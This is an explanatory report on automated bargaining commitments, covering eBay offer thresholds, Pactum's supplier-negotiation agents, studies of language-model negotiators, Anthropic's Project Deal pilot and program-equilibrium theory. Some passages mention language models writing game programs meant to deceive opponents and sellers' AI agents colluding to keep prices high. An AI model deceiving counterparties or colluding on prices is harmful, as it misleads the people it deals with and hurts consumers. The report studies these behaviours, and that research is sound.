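Under eBay's Best Offer option, a buyer can offer less than the listed price, and the seller can accept, decline or make a counteroffer. Most of the research uses data from 2012 and 2013, when each side could make three offers and each offer expired after 48 hours. (eBay now gives British sellers 24 hours to respond.)

A seller can have eBay answer some buyers' offers by entering two secret prices. For example, a seller who lists a lamp at $100 can set eBay to automatically accept offers above $85 and decline offers below $60. The seller then has to answer only the offers in between.

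The other side can't see these thresholds, just as it can't see the maximum that a user enters in eBay's proxy bidder. They can't affect a buyer's first offer unless the buyer guesses that they exist. A buyer can learn a little by trying different offers, but three attempts are far too few to reveal the rule. ChannelX (2025) describes research led by Miruna Cotet, who hypothesised that eBay sellers who are slow to reject an offer reveal that it tempted them. Automatic refusals may hide this hesitation because they are immediate.

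However, the thresholds probably do not make sellers tougher. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen (2023) assume that the seller's reservation price lies between the two thresholds, which is consistent with their separate estimates of sellers' reservation prices for a popular mobile phone. If they are right, eBay declines only offers that the seller would have refused anyway. The lamp seller makes a real commitment only by setting the lower threshold above the lowest price worth accepting.

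Automatic acceptance, by contrast, commits the seller to a sale. If a buyer who would have paid $95 offers $86, eBay accepts before the seller can ask for more. Mercari's *How does Offer work for sellers?* describes a similar tool that accepts any offer within the seller's range and answers a lower one with a single automatic counteroffer.

For the average product in one of Freyberger and Larsen's comparisons, sellers had set thresholds in about a third of negotiations. Across all 44 products, Freyberger and Larsen estimated how often bargaining fails even though the buyer values the item more than the seller does. For the median product, this happened in at least 35% of the negotiations where a deal was possible. This minimum failure rate was 10 percentage points lower when the seller had set thresholds. But the share of negotiations that ended in a sale was almost the same, so the difference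 came from a lower estimate of how many deals were possible. Sellers also choose whether to use thresholds, so this is weak evidence that thresholds help.

eBay also lets sellers send offers to buyers automatically and switch off counteroffers, which comes closer to Schelling's single final demand. Unlike a secret threshold, this offer is visible to the buyer before they decide. But the seller can change the settings later, so a buyer may still do better by waiting.

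### How people bargain on eBay

Backus, Blake and colleagues analysed more than 25 million of these negotiations in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2018). The average first offer was 61% of the listed price. The two sides reached a deal in 45% of negotiations, and in those deals the buyer paid an average of 73% of the listed price.

Rubinstein's model explains some of this. Sellers accepted about a third of first offers immediately. Buyers who chose the slowest delivery option, which the researchers took as a sign of patience, paid less for used goods, by about 7% of the item's usual price. The researchers found no such effect for new goods. But the model doesn't explain why more than half of the negotiations failed, or why people conceded step by step. The abstract of the 2020 version, also called *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, lists gradual and reciprocal concessions among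 the patterns that existing theories cannot explain.

People also liked to split the difference. An offer exactly halfway between the last two was 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the success rates of other offers would predict, and it succeeded more often than some slightly more generous offers. A program that never changes its offer gives up this advantage.

Sellers who barely lowered their prices often lost the sale. In negotiations that ended with the seller's response to the buyer's second offer, sellers who accepted had already cut their price by about $13, while those who declined had cut it by less than $6. The items in the failed negotiations were more expensive, so the difference is even larger as a share of the price.

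Send and Serena studied 6.7 million negotiations with a counteroffer. In only 1.3% of them, the seller answered the buyer's offer by repeating the listed price. Of these negotiations, 9.6% led to a deal, compared with 32.3% of the others, and the sellers who got a deal did not get a significantly better price. Sellers who repeated the listed price were also less likely to reach a deal than sellers who conceded a little, up to a fifth of the gap between the listed price and the buyer's offer.

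These figures leave out sellers who declined, a much more common way of standing firm. In Backus and colleagues' data, sellers declined 40% of first offers. The best predictor of whether a seller would repeat the price was whether that seller had done so with earlier buyers. This fits Abreu and Gul's assumption that some bargainers are obstinate by nature, although such sellers could also be listing every item at the lowest price they will accept.

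### A program trained on those negotiations

Etan Green and Barry Plunkett used the same data to train programs to bargain as buyers and sellers. In *The Science of the Deal* (2022), they report that the buyer program opened lower than human buyers and bargained longer. Simple strategies based on it bought more items than human buyers did, at lower prices. The program's advantage came partly from patience, as in Rubinstein's model, but it could keep bargaining without repeating the same demand.

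According to Send and Serena, an earlier draft found that a buyer could do nearly as well as possible with a much less rigid strategy, offering two-thirds of the listed price and then accepting whatever counteroffer came back. For the $100 lamp, that means offering $67, slightly more than the average buyer's 61%.

The seller program was tougher and rejected most first offers, especially generous ones (Green and Plunkett, 2023, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). A buyer who offers $90 for the lamp has shown that it is worth at least that much to them. When the program refused, buyers often assumed the price was firm and paid the full $100. These refusals resemble the bluff in Abreu and Gul's model, because the program was not committed to refusing later offers.

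These results come from simulations. Training requires millions of negotiations, so Green and Plunkett first trained a neural network to predict how people on eBay behave, then had their programs bargain with it. The network was not trained on the text of buyers' and sellers' messages, which probably influence whether people accept an offer. It also reflected a market in which a refusal usually came from a person. If many sellers used the same program, buyers could learn that a quick refusal doesn't mean the price is firm, and the tactic would lose much of its value.

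### Pactum and Walmart

Pactum sells a program that negotiates contracts with suppliers by chat, and the program was in commercial use before companies began to deploy modern language models as bargainers. Fortune (2021) reports that Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand drew inspiration from Chris Voss, a former FBI negotiator who advises against splitting the difference. Splitting the difference worked well on eBay, where buyers and sellers haggle over one item's price, but it may not work as well for contracts with several terms to trade.

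Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. About 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring people to negotiate would have cost more than it gained, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Without Pactum's program, therefore, there would often have been no negotiation. DeWitt (2022), who revived the project at Walmart's international division, says that a pilot began in Canada in January 2021 and that Walmart used suppliers' feedback to improve the system.

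Pactum's program negotiates payment terms and price discounts with Walmart's suppliers, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Pactum's *Capture savings* explains that before launch, customers set rules and thresholds for what the program can accept, with different limits for different regions or types of purchase, and that anything outside those limits goes to the customer's staff.

These limits are less binding than those on Schelling's purchasing agent, because Pactum's customers have people available to handle exceptions. A supplier who suspects that a person would agree to better terms has a reason to refuse the program's best offer. The limit is firmer when the supplier expects nobody to step in, or when the contract is too small to be worth anyone's time.

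How much the program can settle alone also varies. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* says that Walmart uses AI to agree on restocking terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a person approves the final agreement.

In the pilot, Walmart aimed to reach agreement with 20% of 89 suppliers and did so with 64%, or about 57. These figures come from the blog of Packative, a vendor, which credits them to the Harvard Business Review article. Walmart later extended the program to more than 2,000 suppliers. Pactum says over 50 large companies now use its software for $55 billion of spending.

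All of these figures come from firms with an interest in the program's success, and DeWitt, who co-wrote the article about the pilot, also ran the pilot. The 64% agreement rate is evidence that many suppliers will settle with a program, but it is a poor measure of firmness. A program could reach the same rate by conceding quickly, or by asking for little from suppliers who had never had a chance to negotiate. To measure firmness, researchers would need the limits Walmart set and the full sequence of offers, including those from the 32 or so suppliers who did not agree.

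## Do language models hold firm when they bargain?

Unlike a bargaining program that concedes by a formula, a language model has no fixed schedule to follow in every negotiation. Its owner describes the task in words, usually with a reservation price, and the model chooses each offer and writes the message that goes with it. If it does not concede, the cause may be a tendency from its training, an instruction in its prompt or the reservation price its owner set.

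Most of the evidence comes from simulations, but Anthropic ran a pilot with real goods in December 2025. The models in these studies date from late 2023 to spring 2026, and newer ones have since replaced all of them.

### Opening offers

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. Each of four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 bargained 100 times with a copy of itself. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which people negotiated over the same house.

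People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint. As buyers, all four models started from about $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. As sellers, several of the models revealed their limit early, against their instructions. Shah and colleagues see the buyers' starting point as a failure to judge the range, but it was profitable. With two of the models, the typical price was $225,000, which gives the buyer the whole gain.

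To measure firmness, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers. On such a curve, most of the movement happens in a short window. Their Concession-Rigidity Index is:

1 − (length of the window ÷ number of turns)

If a seller makes most of its concessions within 1.5 turns of a six-turn negotiation, the index is 0.75. A seller that concedes steadily throughout has an index near 0.

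| Negotiators | Buyer's index | Seller's index | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.01 | 0.58 | $225,000 |

By this measure, the models are much more flexible buyers than people are. Yet the buyer with the lowest score, GPT-4.1 mini, paid the lowest price the seller could accept. It also had the flattest curve, so it probably hardly changed its offers. The index can rate such a buyer as flexible because its offers contain no burst of concessions. Shah and colleagues also describe the index as the share of turns without a concession, which is a different quantity.

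Bargaining power had little effect on the prices the models agreed to. Six further scenarios varied each side's time pressure and alternatives to a deal. GPT-4.1 nano typically settled at $235,000 in four of them, including one with a strong buyer and one with a weak seller. For GPT-4.1 mini, background information mattered more than bargaining power. Its median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios without details of the house and its neighbours, and between $230,000 and $233,800 with them.

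The other side's opening price also matters. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), Google models from 2023 and 2024 bargained for a camera. The table shows the average price they paid.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer makes the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $445 | $432 | $423 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470 | $455 | $435 |
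| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481 | $476 | $486 |

When the seller opened $30 lower, the final price fell by $5 to $15. Making the first offer helped two of the three buyers but not Gemini 1.5 Flash. Making the first offer therefore helps a model little if it cannot choose a good opening price or stay near it.

### Holding out and giving way

A seller that opens with a high price may still lower it. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 bargain over second-hand and new consumer goods in 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds each. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

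As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times its reservation price on average, while the other four opened at about twice theirs. But o3 also conceded fastest, giving up 55% of its remaining margin each round. If its reservation price were $100, it would open at $304, then ask for $192 and $141 in the next two rounds. It kept 77% of the available gain, more than any other seller, and reached a deal in almost 96% of the negotiations where one was possible. A buyer who knew this pattern could get a lower price by waiting a round or two, as they could with a program that concedes on a schedule.

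Gemini 2.5 Pro was a firmer seller. It conceded 43% of its margin per round and kept 73% of the gain, but had the lowest deal rate of the five sellers, at 92%. But conceding quickly did not guarantee more deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and ended with the smallest share of the gain (24%) and the lowest deal rate (86%). All five models received the same advice to open aggressively and make progressively smaller concessions, so the differences between them come from the models, not the prompt.

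Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested newer models, including several from the spring of 2026. Thirteen models each negotiated 1,800 times with a simulated opponent whose hidden limit, urgency and temperament the researchers controlled. They also tested simple programs that concede a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. The table covers the negotiations in which a deal was possible and counts a failed negotiation as a gain of zero.

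| Negotiator | Deals reached | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 52% | 19% |
| Program conceding 30% per offer | 100% | 39% |
| Program conceding 1% per offer | 92% | 27% |

The program that barely conceded earned less than the one that conceded steadily. This may not hold against other opponents, because the simulated opponent's willingness to accept depends partly on how the agent has conceded so far.

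Each model kept to a recognisable style against every type of opponent it faced. Some opened high and held firm, others opened high and conceded, and others accepted early. A competitor who has bargained with a model many times could therefore predict roughly how firm it will be. But a style, unlike a commitment, does not stop the model from accepting less.

Older models were often too generous. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people, two models from May 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and a purpose-built statistical program. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The program estimated what the chips were worth to the other players, proposed the trade with the highest expected profit and updated its estimates after each response.

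The statistical programs achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible joint gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, people achieved 59% and GPT-4o 62%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, whereas the language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes at a loss to themselves. Other copies of the same model readily accepted these offers.

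The statistical programs asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused. But the programs accepted any trade proposed to them that earned them something. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the study does not show how much such a program would take from a generous language model.

### What the prompt can change

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied how much firmness depends on the model and how much on its instructions. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models that OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released in 2024 and 2025. In each, a seller and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low.

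The prompts also gave both agents each side's patience as a number between 0.4 and 0.9, which works like δ in Rubinstein's model. The side with the higher number should get more.

The buyer's share of the gain changed with which side was more patient, as the theory predicts, but by less than predicted. When only the seller was patient, the buyer received 40%, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When only the buyer was patient, it received 71%, compared with a predicted 91% or so. An analysis of four factors, which did not include the company that made the model, explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

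The company that made the model mattered too. When both sides used the same model, the buyer received on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the companies' top models bargained with one another, Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% of the gain as a seller, GPT-5.2 43% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max only 27%. Capability alone therefore doesn't explain how tough a seller is, since Qwen3-Max was also one of the top models.

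Between two OpenAI models, the stronger one did hold out longer. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5 mini, it took 2.46 rounds to agree and earned $931. When the roles were reversed, GPT-5 mini agreed after 2.03 rounds and earned $680.

An owner can give the agent a patience figure that differs from the owner's own. Liang and Xu calculated what an owner would earn by overstating or understating it. With a true figure of 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their prompt said 0.9. In those cases the owner gains by sending a more patient agent, much as Schelling's house buyer gained by making a bet that changed his own incentives.

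But in the experiment, the researchers told the other side the same figure. In a real negotiation, the other side sees only offers and messages, and any agent can claim it has plenty of time. Liang and Xu did not test whether the results hold when the figure is secret. More patience is also not always better. When the true figure was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if the prompt understated it.

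### Keeping to the reservation price

Recent models hold most firmly to the limit in their instructions. Liang and Xu told every agent to refuse contracts that would lose money. At least one side still accepted a loss in 36% of negotiations with GPT-4o mini and 20% of those with Qwen2.5-14B, both 2024 models. None of the three top models accepted a loss when bargaining with a copy of itself.

A strong opponent can push a weaker model past its limit. Bergemann and colleagues included cases in which the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal meant a loss for at least one side. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases when o3 was the buyer. Its average across all five buyers was 2.3%, so practically all of its loss-making sales were to o3.

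Newer models rarely make this mistake. Zhang and colleagues gave each of thirteen models 600 cases in which no acceptable deal existed. Twelve models never reached a deal, and the other did so once. Keeping to a limit is separate from haggling hard. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly when an acceptable deal existed but kept to its limit when none did, while GLM-5.1 opened high and held firm but sometimes made offers beyond its limit.

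An agent has to refuse deals that would lose money, so refusing them is not a commitment. As with eBay's secret thresholds, an owner could turn the agent's obedience to its limit into a commitment by setting that limit stricter than the true one, but would gain only if the other side believed the agent would stick to it.

### Training a model to hold out

Training can also make a model firmer. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, played both sides. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the models bargained with GPT-4.1 and received a score for each result.

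Imitation roughly doubled the share of the gain that the models kept. When the smaller model sold to GPT-4.1, its share rose from 33% to 61% while its deal rate fell by only ten percentage points, so it earned more overall. The larger model became too firm. Before imitation, it reached a deal as a seller with GPT-4.1 in 97% of negotiations and kept 39% of the gain, or about 38% if failed negotiations count as zero. After imitation, it reached a deal in only 49%. Bergemann and colleagues report that trained sellers kept at most 68% of the gain in completed deals, so the larger model earned no more than about 34% overall.

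Reinforcement learning undid most of the change. The larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99%, and its share of the gain fell back to 40%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. The models scored zero for the outcome whether they walked away or accepted a loss, and any profitable deal scored more than zero, so walking away from a bad offer was never better than accepting it.

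The smaller model also began to accept losses again. When no good deal existed, it sold to GPT-4.1 in 4% of negotiations before any training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% after reinforcement learning. A developer who rewards an agent mainly for closing deals may thus remove the firmness its owner wants.

### Warm words and concessions

Language models write messages as well as offers, so their tone can affect a negotiation. Liang and Xu describe an open competition by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated with each other 182,812 times. Warm language influenced the outcomes of these negotiations. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, also by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often and found more trades that benefited both sides.

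Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate in Zhang and colleagues' test but kept much less of the gain than Claude Opus 4.6. Warmth may also work partly because the other side concedes too much. In the same test, all thirteen models earned less when the opponent's messages revealed its mood and intentions than when the messages were neutral, losing 1% to 6% of the available gain. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much, even though a message's tone did not affect the simulated opponent's next price.

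The differences between models persist when agents cannot talk. When Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers, buyers still did best with Alibaba's models and worst with OpenAI's. But removing the messages can help one side. When GPT-5 mini bargained with itself, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%.

### Anthropic's pilot with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week marketplace for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco, each with a budget of $100. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. The answers became the prompt for that person's agent. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on the company's chat system, and the participants could not intervene.

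Anthropic ran the marketplace four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The deals in one of the all-Opus runs were real, and people handed over the goods. Participants learned which run it was only after completing a survey. The agents in that run agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

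| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 points higher | No |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | Yes |

The price differences are large compared with the median sale price of $12. The same broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus had asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku had asked for $40 and let a buyer bargain it down. The ruby's higher price therefore came as much from a higher asking price and more bidders as from a refusal to concede.

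In one negotiation over the bicycle, both agents used Opus and neither held firm. The seller suggested about $75 and said it was "open to talking it through". The buyer offered $55, the seller proposed splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer accepted.

Instructions to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who gave such instructions sold their items for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After accounting for asking prices, the effect was about $1 and not statistically significant. These sellers were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who gave such instructions did not pay less. With only 69 participants, the pilot could have missed a modest effect.

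People did not seem to notice when a weaker model represented them. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a difference that chance could explain. Owners who cannot tell good results from poor ones have little reason to replace a weak agent or give it stricter limits.

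The pilot is stronger evidence than a simulation because the items and the people's wishes were real. But the comparison between Opus and Haiku comes from the two mixed runs, and nobody exchanged the goods sold in those. The participants were also colleagues at the company that makes the model, who had volunteered and were spending money the company had given them. One asked the agent to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Agents that represent competing firms may face tougher opponents.

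### Could the other side rely on an agent's position?

Some companies already use language models to negotiate. Liang and Xu cite Walmart, which uses Pactum's agents, and note that other vendors manage negotiations for large buyers such as Boeing and BP. On Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace in China, an agent called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers. Bergemann and colleagues mention that its developers tested it with real sellers. These examples show that companies trust language models to negotiate, but they don't show how firmly the models bargain. When a company sets limits in advance, as Pactum's customers do, a refusal may come from those limits rather than from the model.

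In the experiments, firmness depended mainly on the model and the numbers in its prompt. Higher asking prices and more patience changed the results, and recent models almost always kept to their reservation prices. A general instruction to be tough had no clear effect in Anthropic's pilot. But results varied considerably when different people wrote prompts for the same model in an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) that Liang and Xu describe.

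None of these agents could bind itself to a final demand in a way the other side could verify. They may not even stick to their offers. In one of Oh and colleagues' transcripts, GPT-4o mini, as a buyer, offered $480, then $475, then $450, and then $480 again. A seller who had treated the $450 as final would have lost $30.

The rules of the marketplace determined what the other side could rely on. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, a price in a message isn't binding, but a formal offer binds both sides once it is accepted. Zhang and colleagues' simulator does not let an agent take back a concession. Under either rule, an agent can still make a better offer in the next round. A limit on rounds makes the last offer final, but the agents in Liang and Xu's experiments agreed after three rounds on average, long before the limit of ten.

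The common standards for connecting agents do not fill this gap. Albayaydh and Zhao explain that Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which more than 150 organisations have adopted, specifies how agents find each other and exchange messages, but not what makes a negotiation sound. They propose a separate program that checks each message against the negotiation's rules before delivering it. This program could block offers that break the rules, but to make a final demand credible, it would also have to stop the agent's owner from changing the agent's instructions.

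## What makes an automated commitment stronger or weaker?

Most owners can rewrite their program at any time, so a commitment is stronger when something outside the program stops them and the other side can see that it does. Courts, digital signatures and public code can each help. A manager who can override the program weakens the commitment. Rules that limit how quickly or how often firms change prices can strengthen or weaken it.

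### When the law holds a firm to its program's words

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that travellers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline did not allow retroactive claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

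The ruling rests on negligent misrepresentation, not on contract. Moffatt won because the airline had been careless and he had reasonably relied on the answer when buying the tickets. A customer who read the same answer after paying would have had a much weaker claim. Business Law Today notes that the ruling did not come from a court, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

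The law is firmer once two sides have made a deal. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal applied a similar principle to a cryptocurrency trading program. Its programmer had entered a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, to be used when market prices were missing. A fault at the exchange triggered that price, and the exchange cancelled the resulting trades. The court held that the exchange had no right to cancel them, since the programmer had not set the price to exploit a mistake he knew others would make.

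These rules make promises more binding but do little for threats. If a seller's agent offers a lamp for $80 and a buyer accepts, a court can hold the seller to $80. If the agent announces that it will never take less than $80 and then takes $70, nobody has a reason to sue. A bargainer who wants to be bound to a tough demand still needs something like the bet in Schelling's example, which makes giving in expensive.

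### Signed payment mandates

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, together with more than 60 other organisations. It lets a shop check that a person authorised an agent's purchase. The shopper signs a mandate with a cryptographic key, so any later change to it can be detected. A shopper who is present signs for the exact goods and price. If the agent will make the purchase alone, the shopper signs in advance and sets conditions such as a price limit and a deadline.

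Suppose a shopper would pay up to $200 for headphones but signs a mandate allowing an agent to spend at most $150. A seller who can read the mandate knows that the agent has no authority to pay $160. But the shopper can sign a new mandate within seconds, so the seller may hold out for one. Setting the limit at the full $200 would hurt the shopper in bargaining, because the seller would then know exactly how much to ask.

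In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to lower the cost of enforcing commitments, since agents can write contracts and monitor compliance cheaply. They also argue that an agent must learn when to defer to its owner, which would make its last offer less firm, as with Pactum's program.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It carries out its terms without anyone's approval, and its author often can't change it later. Schelling's house buyer could deposit $5,000 in a smart contract that sends the money to a charity if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The seller then couldn't pay a third party to cancel the bet. But the contract needs a reliable report of the sale price, and the buyer and seller could report $16,000 and settle the rest in cash.

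Publishing a commitment can also invite others to exploit it. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the operators who put blockchain transactions in order can see them before they take effect. Suppose a token costs $100 and a trader's order allows a price up to $105. An operator can buy first, pushing the price up to $105, let the trader buy at that price, and then sell. The paper cites losses of $20 million from exploited commitments.

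An AI agent that relies on such a commitment must also know that the other side is running the program it claims to run. One way to verify this is with a cryptographic proof. In 2023, such proofs were possible for models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but running a model with a proof took 10 to 20 times as long. Most deployed systems instead monitored behaviour and penalised cheating, which fails when the gain from a single act of cheating exceeds the penalty. Firms may also refuse to reveal their code for commercial reasons.

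### Programs that read each other's code

If two programs could read each other's code, they could cooperate even in a single encounter. On a single day, the two shops that can charge only $10 or $14 face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by charging $10 whatever the other does, so both charge $10 and earn $200 each, instead of the $224 each would earn if both charged $14.

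In *Program equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that reads the other player's program before acting. A shop could submit this one:

- If the other program is identical to this one, charge $14.
- Otherwise, charge $10.

If both shops submit this program, each earns $224. A shop that submits a program with different text faces a rival charging $10 and can earn at most $200, so neither has a reason to switch. This holds even if the shops never deal with each other again and neither can punish the other later.

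This program is fragile because a single extra space in the rival's code makes the two texts different. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) proposed a sturdier version in *Robust program equilibrium*. In the shops' case, it would charge $14 with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it would simulate how the rival's program responds to it and charge the same price as the simulated rival. Two such programs always charge $14, and the 5% chance keeps them from simulating each other forever. A shop that always charges $10 would earn only about $202 against it.

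Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010) that two players with a rich enough set of conditional commitments can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. For the shops, that minimum is $200. They could settle on $224 each, or they could use a shared random draw that lets the first shop undercut the second with a probability of 3/7. The first would then earn about $231 on average and the second only $200. Better commitment devices therefore make more bargains possible but don't determine which one the players reach.

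In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write game-playing programs and revise them over repeated rounds in which each side could read the other's code. Some of the programs were cooperative, while others were designed to maximise their own payoff or to deceive the other side. Being able to read the code therefore makes cooperation possible, but it also gives a clever opponent more to exploit.

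Competing shops don't normally publish their pricing code, so this remains theory and simulation. Publishing it would also be legally risky, because a program that charges more only when its rival runs the same program looks a lot like a written offer to fix prices.

### Managers who step in

Many commercial pricing systems let a person change the program's price. Matthew Leisten's *Algorithmic competition, with humans* models competition between firms whose managers can override their algorithms. In the two-shop example, overrides weaken the commitment to match prices. Suppose the first shop's program instantly copies the second shop's price, so the second shop does best at $15. If the first shop's manager overrides the program on a random 20% of days and undercuts with the most profitable reply, the second shop's best price falls to $13.70. It falls to $12.27 with overrides on half of all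 days, and to $10.71, the ordinary leader's price, with overrides every day.

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* models a market in which sellers' AI agents keep prices high together, and finds that even one person who prices by hand can bring prices down. The result is theoretical and assumes that this person learns reasonably well which prices are profitable.

In an experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants ran competing firms and could use a self-learning program that tended to collude. Some could hand over pricing at the start of each series of rounds, while others received recommendations that they could override. An earlier version of the paper reports that participants delegated between 45% and 86% of the time, and more often when they could override, so owners may be more willing to use a program that binds them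 less. Prices in both groups were lower than when people set all prices themselves, so overrides alone can't explain the difference.

Firms can also restrict overrides. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied the online fashion retailer Zalando, which lets staff change prices set by its algorithms. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary of the study, describes two field experiments with more than 700,000 products. One experiment blocked human price changes on products where a forecast predicted that they would perform poorly. A retailer that does this to protect its margins also makes its program a firmer commitment, whether or not it intends to.

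Managers can influence prices even when they do nothing. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) found that changing a room price takes hotel managers effort, so their incentives differ from the algorithm's objective. In the study's model, the algorithm therefore biases its recommendations, which leads managers to set worse prices. A rival who sees a hotel's price stay the same can't tell whether the algorithm recommended keeping it or the manager ignored a recommendation to change it.

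### An Australian settlement that slowed one retailer

In August 2014, Australia's competition authority accused five petrol retailers of using a data service, Informed Sources, in a way that weakened competition in Melbourne. The retailers uploaded their stations' prices every 15 or 30 minutes and could see each other's, but drivers could not. In a December 2015 settlement, Coles, one of the five, agreed to leave the service. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) found that margins then rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, or by roughly half, although the authority had expected more competition.

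After Coles left Informed Sources in April 2016, Informed Sources sent people to record prices at about three-quarters of Coles stations every day. The other four retailers could still track Coles's prices, but Coles could no longer follow theirs closely. It changed its prices less often and became less likely to react to nearby rivals. Because it couldn't see most of their price cuts in time to respond, Coles was in effect committed to its price for a while.

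Byrne and colleagues explain the result with a model of two firms at opposite ends of a street, whose customers care about price and distance. Let *c* be each firm's cost per unit and *t* a customer's cost of travelling the whole street. If the firms set prices at the same time, both charge *c* + *t*. If one sets its price first, it charges *c* + 1.5*t* and the other charges *c* + 1.25*t*. The table compares the changes this model predicts with what happened in Melbourne.

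| | Leader in the model | Follower in the model | Coles | Coles's rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | +50% | +25% | +5.9 cents | +3.4 cents |
| Market share | −25% | +25% | −33% | +45% on average |
| Profit | +13% | +56% | +4% | +38% to +77% |

This is some of the best field evidence that a commitment can raise a competitor's prices. The researchers know when Coles lost the data, and no large merger or cost shock explains the change. But the study is about access to data, and the retailers may not have used software to set their prices. Three of the five researchers had also worked for parties to the case, two for the authority and one for 7-Eleven.

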